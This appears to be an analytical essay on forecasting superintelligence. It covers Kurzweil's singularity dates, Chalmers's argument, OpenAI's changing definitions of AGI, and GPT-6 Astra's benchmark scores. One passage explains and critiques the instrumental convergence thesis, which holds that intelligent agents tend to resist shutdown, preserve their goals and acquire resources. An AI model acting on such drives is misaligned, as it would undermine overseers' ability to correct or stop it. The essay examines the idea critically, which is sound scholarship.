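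Yampolskiy's proof does not establish his conclusion that completely safe AI will always be impossible. If a chess program checks every move against the rules before playing it, its programmers can guarantee that it will never make an illegal move, even though they can't predict which legal moves it will choose. Safety is harder outside chess because nobody has a complete list of the actions to forbid.

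### When nobody knows the goal

All these chess forecasts depend on knowing that the player wants to win. In a variant called losing chess, the first player to get rid of all their pieces wins. A spectator who mistook it for ordinary chess would see a strong player give away a queen and assume the move was part of a brilliant plan. The more they trusted the player's skill, the more confidently they would misread the game. Forecasts made under Vingean uncertainty have the same weakness, because if somebody is wrong about a superintelligence's goal, greater confidence in its ability makes the forecast worse.

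A chessboard also limits what can happen. Yudkowsky remarks that a novice can't imagine everything a powerful program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock over the pieces. In the wider world, an agent might use facts that people have not discovered, and so succeed with a strategy they would not recognise as promising. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, even though they were just as human. Still, a tenth-century general who knew that a modern army meant to defeat him could have forecast the result after a brief demonstration of its weapons. Such a forecast depends more on knowing an opponent's aims than on knowing its methods.

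The thesis of instrumental convergence is an attempt to predict what an agent will do when its final goal is unknown. Steve Omohundro proposed a version of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). They argued that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so forecasters could expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to pursue them. An agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to count grains of sand would both do better if they kept running, kept their goals unchanged, improved their abilities and acquired resources.

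People can also reason in the other direction, from behaviour to intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. People could guess that the pipes were made of metal to keep their shape and that the cables carried power efficiently. They could infer that something intelligent had designed the machine for a purpose, even if they never discovered what that purpose was.

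The main weakness of the thesis is that it describes what would be useful for most goals, and a particular system's goal might be an exception. A program that has to finish a short task by noon gains little from acquiring a power station. Real systems also get their goals from training and design, so the few goals that developers choose may not favour seeking resources, even though most possible goals would. A defender of the thesis can reply that developers want agents to carry out long and difficult projects, and that being switched off or running short of computing power is a serious obstacle to such projects. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, since he called his drives tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

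Given this reply, the thesis is a reasonable default for agents with ambitious, long-term goals, but not a law. Yampolskiy goes too far when he calls instrumental goals universal and says that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them. Even where the thesis holds, it gives a much vaguer forecast than an Elo rating does. It gives us reason to expect that an agent will try to gain resources, but we can't predict from it how, when or what for. Bostrom himself warned that an agent might pursue instrumental goals in ways that would not occur to people.

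### Learning from superhuman play

People can sometimes narrow the gap by learning how a stronger player thinks. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, and teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters.

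They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. By the formula above, that lead gives an expected score of about 0.61. In each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a vector v, that distinguished the two. If z⁺ is the activity for a position in the preferred line and z⁻ the activity for its counterpart in a worse line, v had to satisfy

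v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step when the plan was to bring something about, with the inequality reversed when the plan was to avoid something. Of the vectors that met these conditions, they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero and so keeps the concept simple.

Most of the resulting concepts were useless for teaching. To filter them, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated one concept, then tested it on new positions. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. For the second filter, they compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept a concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better. That removed 27.1% of the remaining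 concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

The grandmasters first tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples, and finally tried new positions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying the examples than before. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players learn fixed ideas about which plans suit which positions, while AlphaZero does not.

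The test counted how often the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move, so it directly measured how well people could predict a stronger player. Yampolskiy's proof allows this kind of improvement as long as the predictions remain imperfect. But the sample was very small, and because the grandmasters were compared with their own earlier scores, it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or got used to difficult positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp, but they tested people only on concepts that another network had already learned. The experiment therefore shows that some superhuman chess knowledge is teachable, but it cannot show how much.

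Go provides broader evidence. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and its 37th move in one of the games astonished Lee and the commentators. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than new moves had been in the past.

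This historical comparison has no control group of professionals without access to the programs, so other changes in training may have contributed. Players were also scored by the same kind of program they now learn from, so one who had only memorised the openings it rates highly would score well. But the improvement came soon after the programs did, most likely because players could study with them.

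In both games, people knew what the program was trying to achieve and could test its ideas by playing on. A superintelligence's advice on running an economy might take decades to test, and the testers would also need to know what the superintelligence wanted. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters partly because they were the people most likely to understand AlphaZero's ideas. A beginner might have learned nothing from the same positions. If a mind were as far above the best humans as AlphaZero is above a beginner, it might be unable to teach anyone directly. People could perhaps learn through intermediaries, as a club player can learn from a grandmaster who has studied AlphaZero, but some of the knowledge would probably be lost at each stage.

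## Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near and the word's several meanings

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to a much wider public with his book *The Singularity Is Near*, and he changed its meaning. Vinge had defined the event by the creation of superhuman minds. The book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), instead describes "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil still expects superhuman minds, but he thinks people will become them by merging with their machines. Others had stressed the pace of change before him. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes a 1989 passage from the magazine *Analog* that describes Singularity as a time when the effort to keep up with change overwhelms people. Kurzweil added a theory of why change accelerates and a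 set of dates.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's proposed "law of accelerating returns" states that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so progress grows exponentially. In 2005 he estimated that the pace of innovation doubled every ten years, and the power of information technology about every year. The twenty-first century would therefore bring roughly a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. Ten doublings do multiply a quantity by 1,024, but there is no unit for measuring a year's progress.

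Kurzweil's historical evidence comes from fifteen lists of milestones in evolution and technology, in which the gaps between events shrink steadily. One chart plots each gap against how long ago it began, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie near a straight line, so each gap is roughly a fixed fraction of the time left until the present. Extending the line would fit infinitely many milestones in before the present, so the predicted singularity always falls on the day the chart is drawn.

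The writer Kevin Kelly criticised such an extension in an essay called "The Singularity Is Always Near". In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that nobody can validly extend the chart and said it shows only that change has accelerated. He was right, which means the chart can't be used to predict when the singularity will happen. Even the acceleration may partly reflect what people remember, since anyone who chooses the events for such a chart knows more about the last century than about the last ice age.

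### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

The book's two main dates are for different events. Kurzweil expected that by the end of the 2020s a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse by text so well that people can't distinguish it from a human. He expected the singularity in 2045. On a question-and-answer page about *The Singularity Is Near*, he calls even the merger of people with their technology "just the precursor" to the singularity, which comes when progress is too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

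AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation behind 2045. In outline, it runs:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times as much, and so will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second each year.
3. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
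4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the fourth step because he thinks the machines of the early 2030s will not yet expand intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts objects that he doesn't explain why a billion is the right threshold. If the threshold were one instead of a billion, the same figures would put the singularity in the early 2030s.

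Kurzweil (2024), in *The Singularity is Nearer*, kept both dates, but his newer figures no longer support the 2005 calculation. He reports that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. At that rate it would grow about 1,400-fold between 2031 and 2045, but the 2005 calculation requires a billionfold increase. Better algorithms and higher spending might make up some of the difference, but he would need a new calculation to show it. He also now writes that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, where he used to say a billionfold. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but he appears to have lowered the threshold while keeping the date.

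The 2024 book also brings AGI very close to superintelligence. Kurzweil argues that to pass the Turing test, a program will have to hide abilities such as solving any mathematical problem instantly, or the judges will recognise it as a machine. He concludes that a program that passes will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields. His example supports this only for mathematics, and even a pocket calculator would have to hide its ability at arithmetic.

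At a conference in San Francisco in April 2026, Kurzweil said that the definition of AGI might be vague but that AGI would certainly arrive by 2029, as Lee Bo-hee (2026) reported in the South Korean newspaper *Seoul Shinmun*. That forecast is hard to check without a clear definition of AGI. His forecast about the Turing test is much easier to check, because he has a bet on it with the entrepreneur Mitch Kapor under agreed rules. An independent check is useful because, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil put the accuracy of his own predictions at 86% in 2010, and some outside estimates were much lower.

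### Looking past the event horizon

In the opening chapter, Kurzweil mentions the view that people cannot comprehend the singularity and therefore "cannot look past its event horizon". He adds that he has found looking past it "difficult, although not impossible". He needs this qualification because some of his forecasts lie well beyond 2045. He expects the civilisation of 2099 to perform 10⁶⁰ calculations per second, and he expects intelligence to eventually fill the universe.

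Kurzweil's *Epilogue* (2005) to the same book defends looking past the horizon by analogy with Hawking radiation, which black holes emit and which may carry coded information about what is inside. Even if it does, the analogy is a poor model for forecasting. An outsider would probably have to collect about half of the radiation before learning much, and a black hole with the mass of the Sun would take some 10⁶⁷ years to evaporate. History also has no equivalent of the radiation, since no signal reaches people from the future.

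Kurzweil argues more convincingly that physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole without having been there. They can because they have good grounds to think general relativity still holds just inside the horizon. Kurzweil relies on a growth trend instead of such a theory, and he must show that the trend will continue when a new kind of mind is responsible for it.

Kurzweil forecasts how much computation a future civilisation will have, but not what it will think. He asks how people whose brains are limited to at most 10¹⁹ calculations per second could imagine what a civilisation with 10⁶⁰ will think and do. These positions are consistent, much as a chess spectator can predict the winner without predicting the moves. But the forecast he calls most important is that the new intelligence will still represent human civilisation and that "future machines will be human". That is a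 forecast about values, which no trend in computing supports, and it depends on humans and machines merging as he hopes.

Kurzweil has also changed which part of the black hole the metaphor refers to. He told Kelly in 2006 that it refers to the event horizon, not to a point of infinity. In 2024 he cited the centre of the black hole instead, and said he uses the metaphor to describe people's inability to comprehend the change "with our current level of intelligence". He expects people to improve their minds quickly enough to adapt, so the horizon exists only for those who do not.

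The word "singularity" is wrong as a description of Kurzweil's growth curves, because exponential growth never becomes infinite in a finite time. This is also true of the "double" exponential growth he sees in computing, where the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil acknowledges the point, writing that there is "no discontinuity, no rupture" and that growth rates remain finite.

The book relies instead on the "knee of the curve", when an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. But the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph. A plot of 2^t that ends at t = 10 seems to turn upward at about 7, and one that ends at t = 20 seems to turn at about 17. Kurzweil conceded to Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but said that its consequences change. When the early internet doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists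 cared, but a doubling from 10 million transformed far more lives. This is a good reply, but it means that dating the singularity requires knowing what a given amount of computing can do, which the curve doesn't show.

### Three schools under one name

By 2007 people were using "singularity" for at least three theories. Yudkowsky (2007) separated them in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

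| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Predicting a superhuman mind takes an equally intelligent one, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
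| Intelligence explosion | Minds smarter than any human can use their intelligence to become smarter still | The feedback runs away and rapidly produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

One person can hold all three core claims, which support each other. The strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, past the creation of smarter-than-human AI and on to 2099. If the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, the forecaster has no business doing so. If intelligence explodes, the forecast will be far too slow, because progress will run at the speed of transistors and not of human neurons. Absolute unpredictability also conflicts with the explosion, since anyone who says that the feedback will end in superintelligence is predicting what smarter minds will achieve. (Vinge himself had retreated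 from the strong claim by 1998.)

Whether the feedback runs away depends on how many further improvements each one makes possible on average. At an average of 0.9, an initial improvement leads to a total of ten, counting itself, before the process stops. At 1.1, the fiftieth generation alone contains about 117 improvements. Yudkowsky's strong claim is that the average exceeds 1, as in a nuclear chain reaction, but he doesn't measure it.

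Kurzweil expects progress to follow smooth curves, with self-improving machines sustaining it once human engineers can no longer keep up. Yudkowsky thinks such machines would make progress depart from those curves, and Kurzweil's own illustration seems to support Yudkowsky. Kurzweil writes that scientists who were a million times more intelligent and worked a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. If so, it is hard to see why machines that reach the human level in 2029 would need sixteen more years to bring about the singularity. Kurzweil could answer that his singularity also requires people to merge with the machines, and that brain implants take time to develop however fast their designers think.

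### Chalmers's argument in steps

Chalmers made the fullest attempt to keep the steps apart in his 2010 paper. He noted that some people use "singularity" loosely for rapid change with unpredictable consequences, and others strictly for speed and intelligence that become infinite. He chose the moderate sense of an intelligence explosion and defined three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His argument, which assumes at every step that no "defeater" intervenes, is:

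1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial.

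To support the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that the emulation would be AI. Some philosophers object that an emulation might lack consciousness or real understanding. He sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system that acted superintelligently would transform the world either way.

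The second premise needs separate support, because a faithful copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. Chalmers thinks it natural to expect AI+ soon after AI, because computer technology always advances. This is reasonable for software that engineers know how to improve, but less so for a copied brain that nobody understands. Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines applies mainly to the third premise.

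Chalmers also separates intelligence from speed. If human-level AIs double the speed of computers every two years of their own working time, the first doubling takes two calendar years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. Unlike Kurzweil's curves, this is a true finite-time singularity, though Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop it. A machine could go through all those doublings without becoming more intelligent in his sense.

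The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper does define them, but its definitions compare the sizes of gaps in intelligence, which requires a scale that measures distance as well as rank. Chalmers assumes such a scale for simplicity and acknowledges that critics might reject it.

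He was more cautious than Kurzweil about dates. He thought software was the main obstacle, which makes hardware trends a poor guide, and in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. He put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at somewhat over half.

### What general readers learned

These distinctions mostly failed to reach the public. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* defines the singularity as the point at which technological innovation radically transforms society, especially "the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence", and also as the transition to posthumanity. Because dictionaries record how people use words, this is good evidence that readers now learn of the singularity through AGI. The entry's earliest quotation, from Vinge's *Omni* column, concerns intelligences greater than our own and does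 not mention AGI.

The dictionary also quotes a *New Yorker* article from April 2011, written after the IBM computer Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* The article describes Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when AI becomes "as strong as, if not stronger than, human kind". Kurzweil predicts that AI will equal people in 2029 and places the singularity in 2045, so a reader who took the singularity to mean AI merely equalling people would expect it sixteen years too early. The words "if not stronger than" cover everything from AGI to superintelligence.

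Other writers confused the singularity with the event horizon. Black Gate's *33 Years to Immortality. Maybe* says that in 2045 "we will reach Event Horizon, aka the Singularity", and Computerwoche's *QuickStudy* says that cosmologists use "singularity" to describe event horizons.

Kurzweil contributed to the confusion. He told an interviewer for WNYC Studios that the singularity basically means that the non-biological part of our intelligence will predominate, then described it as a billionfold gain by 2045. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he calls 2045 the point "where we no longer have control of AI", which does not fit well with the idea of humans merging with AI. He also told Kelly that the singularity is not a discrete event, but calls it an event in the 2024 book. If it is a period without a clear beginning, anyone can easily claim that it has started, as several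 executives have done recently.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", a line quoted in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Some Protestants believe that at the Rapture, Christ will take the faithful up to heaven. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, John Horgan similarly compared Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines to a leading geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan was astonished that clever people believe such things, but a resemblance to religion doesn't make a forecast false.

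Comparing the singularity to religion can support a serious argument about evidence. People badly want to escape death, and religious movements that promised salvation within their members' lifetimes have a long record of failed dates. A forecast that makes a similar promise deserves extra suspicion, because hope may have influenced the choice of date. Much in Kurzweil's book fits this argument. He describes his own discovery of the singularity as "a progressive awakening", uses the word "singularitarian" for someone who has reflected on what it means for their own life, and writes that our mortality will be in our own hands. The last of his six epochs is "The Universe Wakes Up". Lee reports that Kurzweil now expects that by 2032, when he will be 84, medicine will give back a full year of life for every year that passes. In 2016 he expected this in about 2029.

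Yudkowsky answers that people who dismiss the singularity as "geek religion" have missed all three of the interesting theories. That is a fair reply to the joke, but someone with a theory can also be guilty of wishful thinking. The record of Kurzweil's predicted dates is a better reply. If hope alone kept the end of ageing a fixed number of years away, his date for it would have moved by ten years between 2016 and 2026, but it moved by about three. His date for the Turing test has not moved since 1999. Vinge considered human extinction possible, which is hardly wishful, although religions have prophesied catastrophes too.

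The suspicion is therefore a good reason to discount Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing, because he has the most at stake in them personally and his date has already slipped. It matters little for Chalmers's argument, because readers can examine his premises one at a time without knowing what he hopes for.

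## OpenAI's changing use of "artificial general intelligence"

Chalmers defined his terms first and kept to them, so readers can test his argument one premise at a time. OpenAI also started with a definition of AGI, in 2018, but its contract with Microsoft later tied the term to profits and then to a panel's verdict. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said that people could decide for themselves whether its latest model qualified as AGI. The term was about twenty years old when OpenAI adopted it, and its first users had other purposes.

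### Before OpenAI

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reproduces his definition in a survey of the term. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. This is a demanding test, because a system that could run a car factory but not plan a supply convoy would fail it.

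Few people noticed Gubrud's phrase, and others arrived at it separately. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book on machines with broad abilities, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Musser describes AGI as the banner of researchers who had kept working through the 1990s, when money and interest were scarce. Goertzel told him that people thought you were "a nutcase" if you even talked about building real thinking machines.

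Most of the field was writing programs for narrow tasks at the time. Goertzel's community used "artificial general intelligence" as the name of a research programme, and nobody had to say when it would be finished. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", which he and his colleagues expected machines to pass on the way to superintelligence. OpenAI needed a more definite meaning because it made promises that depended on AGI.

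### Paid work, profit and a panel

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To show that OpenAI had met this definition, someone would have to list the work people are paid for, weight each kind by its value, and compare machines with people on each. The wording doesn't exclude physical work, so nursing and roofing would count. Because "systems" is plural, a literal reading would also include a thousand specialised programs that together beat people at most jobs, even though none of them would be general.

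The weighting causes a further problem, because automation changes what work is worth. If machines took over translation, its price would fall and it would make up a smaller share of the economy, while work that machines could not do would keep its price. A company could therefore automate one trade after another and still not reach "most economically valuable work", unless it had fixed the list of work and the prices at the start. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and asked why it should set the threshold for general intelligence. One answer is that the Charter is a policy document about AI's effects on humanity, and paid work is a large part of those effects. But the Charter would then be defining AGI by its impact, which a system might have without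 being very intelligent.

The Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with suitable values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Whoever decides what counts as AGI therefore also decides when OpenAI must keep this promise.

The term gained commercial significance in July 2019, when OpenAI announced that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces what followed. Under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler notes that this gave OpenAI power over Microsoft, since OpenAI could withdraw its AI by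 reaching AGI.

The Charter's definition of AGI was too vague for a contract worth billions of dollars. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder describes this test as an addition to the Charter's definition, so a system would have to meet both conditions. It adds that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

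This is a reasonable contract term, because it lets investors recover their agreed return before they lose their rights, but it is a poor test of intelligence. If OpenAI and two rivals built systems in the same month that could each do every job better than any person, competition might push prices so low that OpenAI could never earn $100 billion for its investors. Under the contract, its system would then not be AGI. The word "able" could also cause a dispute, because OpenAI could satisfy it with an optimistic forecast that Microsoft didn't believe.

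The companies revised the agreement in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would take a 27% stake in OpenAI and keep access to its technology through 2032, including any models that reached AGI. OpenAI could previously decide on its own that it had reached AGI, but the new terms required an independent panel of experts to verify its declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified a declaration or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

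An expert panel addresses the conflict of interest, but its members still need a definition of AGI to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition had not changed. If The Information's report was accurate, the panel would have spent much of its time assessing a profit forecast, which requires accounting expertise.

On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so a declaration of AGI would no longer cost Microsoft anything. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force. Siegler thinks OpenAI gave it up in return for the freedom to sell through Amazon.

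### "Not a super-useful term"

OpenAI had been looking for alternatives to a single threshold since at least July 2024, when it introduced a five-level scale of progress that runs from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on it. In an interview the following January, summarised in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, Altman said that each of the five levels would count as AGI to some people, that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", and that the levels were meant to replace the yes-or-no question. PYMNTS nevertheless wrote in its headline that OpenAI's new model "Passes AGI Threshold", probably because Altman had also talked about ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with the term in its name.

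In late 2024 Altman also predicted that OpenAI would reach AGI sooner than most people thought and that "it will matter much less". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* contrasts this with the company's statement nearly two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity". The title is fair, because the Charter describes machines that outperform people at most paid work. Such machines would matter a great deal, so an AGI that matters much less is probably less capable. Altman could reply that institutions adopt new tools slowly, but slow adoption would only delay the effects, and his forecast was about how much AGI would matter.

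By August 2025 Altman was calling AGI "not a super-useful term", according to Fortune (2025). Later that year he said on a podcast that AGI might already have passed unnoticed, and that "we never defined that", as Windows Central reported. The Charter's definition was on OpenAI's website throughout. Altman may have meant that nobody had defined AGI precisely enough to check whether it had been reached, which is true, but OpenAI had signed a contract that depended on the term.

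Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" in an interview that Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September 2026. He also said that it was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that declaring AGI would have no significance. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, agreed that it was a marketing term. But he told Information Age that the term was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needed to achieve AGI to keep raising money. The company was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

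Amodei, too, calls AGI a marketing term. Zeteo adds that he expects AI systems to be better than people at most things before long, which is close to what the Charter calls AGI. He therefore objects to the word while making much the same forecast. Altman's remark is harder to assess because, in the same interview, he dismissed the term and said that what it describes had more or less arrived.

### The claims for Astra

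OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Asked at the press briefing whether this was the arrival of AGI, the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there," but did not declare AGI on OpenAI's behalf. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, and quotes his closing words in its headline.

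News reports that day could have given readers different ideas of what OpenAI had claimed. TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) led with Brockman's personal opinion. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported the company's claim that Astra "meaningfully approximates" AGI.

The phrase "AGI era" makes the claim harder to test, because an era can begin gradually and need not begin with any particular system. Brockman seems to have meant something gradual. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports his remark that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he once expected. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he calls AGI "this blurry thing" and says the moment everyone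 would agree on never came.

Brockman did stress one ability, operating a computer as a person does, with a screen, keyboard and mouse. This is relevant to the Charter's definition because a system that can use any software could in principle attempt any desk job. But a demonstration in which Astra formats a contract and books a tennis court cannot show whether it would do those jobs better than the people who now hold them. OpenAI has also defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson objects that this doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with what tools.

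The end of the Microsoft clause probably made Brockman's answer easier to give. If OpenAI's president had said a year earlier that AGI had arrived, he could have started an argument about Microsoft's rights. Astra is also far more capable than the models of 2025, which may explain most of the change in tone. A formal declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI first would still end the Charter's promise to help a rival, which applies only if the rival gets close to AGI "before we do".

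Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less guarded, writing the Monday after the launch that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. But Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that on 23 March Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman he believed AGI had effectively been achieved already. If he was right in March, AGI did not first arrive with Astra in September. He may have applied a different standard each time, or had no particular standard in mind. Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so neither statement is strong evidence that AGI has been achieved.

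Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to years before either statement. He told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", because he considers language an "AGI-complete" task. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a lot about the world, and people can then ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Musser points out that language is a separate faculty in humans, since people who lose it through brain damage can still do maths and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly. This is a good argument for the breadth of the models' abilities, but it doesn't address Morris and colleagues' point about reliable performance.

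By contrast, Joscha Bach, another of the term's early promoters, thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better, which is close to superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas also finds that some people who say "AGI" are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Someone who understood the term in either of these ways would have thought Brockman was claiming much more than he was.

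The table applies these standards to Astra as it was at its release.

| Standard | What would meet it | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | Usable almost anywhere that industry or an army needs human intelligence | Probably fails, since it works through a computer |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Works autonomously and outperforms people at most paid work | Not shown; the launch tests covered selected tasks |
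| Reported Microsoft terms, 2023 | Meets the Charter's definition and can earn early investors about $100 billion | Not shown, and no longer in force |
| Expert panel, 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and the panel verifies it | Never applied |
| Brockman, 2026 | The user thinks it qualifies | Passes for some users |
| Agüera y Arcas | Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Passes, as earlier language models did |
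| Bach | Learns and reasons much better than people after reading far less | Fails |

Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was judging Astra against the whole of human cognition. A system could fail at many such things and still satisfy the Charter, because its definition of AGI covers only economically valuable work.

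### Two scores on one benchmark

Much of the evidence offered for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all the games. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra.

The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model each position and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

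Retained work seems to matter more here than how much the model reasons at each turn. On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. On the Provider Adapter, it ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 96.7% came with the reasoning setting at "none" and still beat the best Standard score by 34 points.

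OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score and claims that Astra has saturated the benchmark. Many reports compared that score with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved on the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, an eightfold improvement. But OpenAI had a reasonable complaint about the Standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed that retained reasoning and compaction let Sol solve all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

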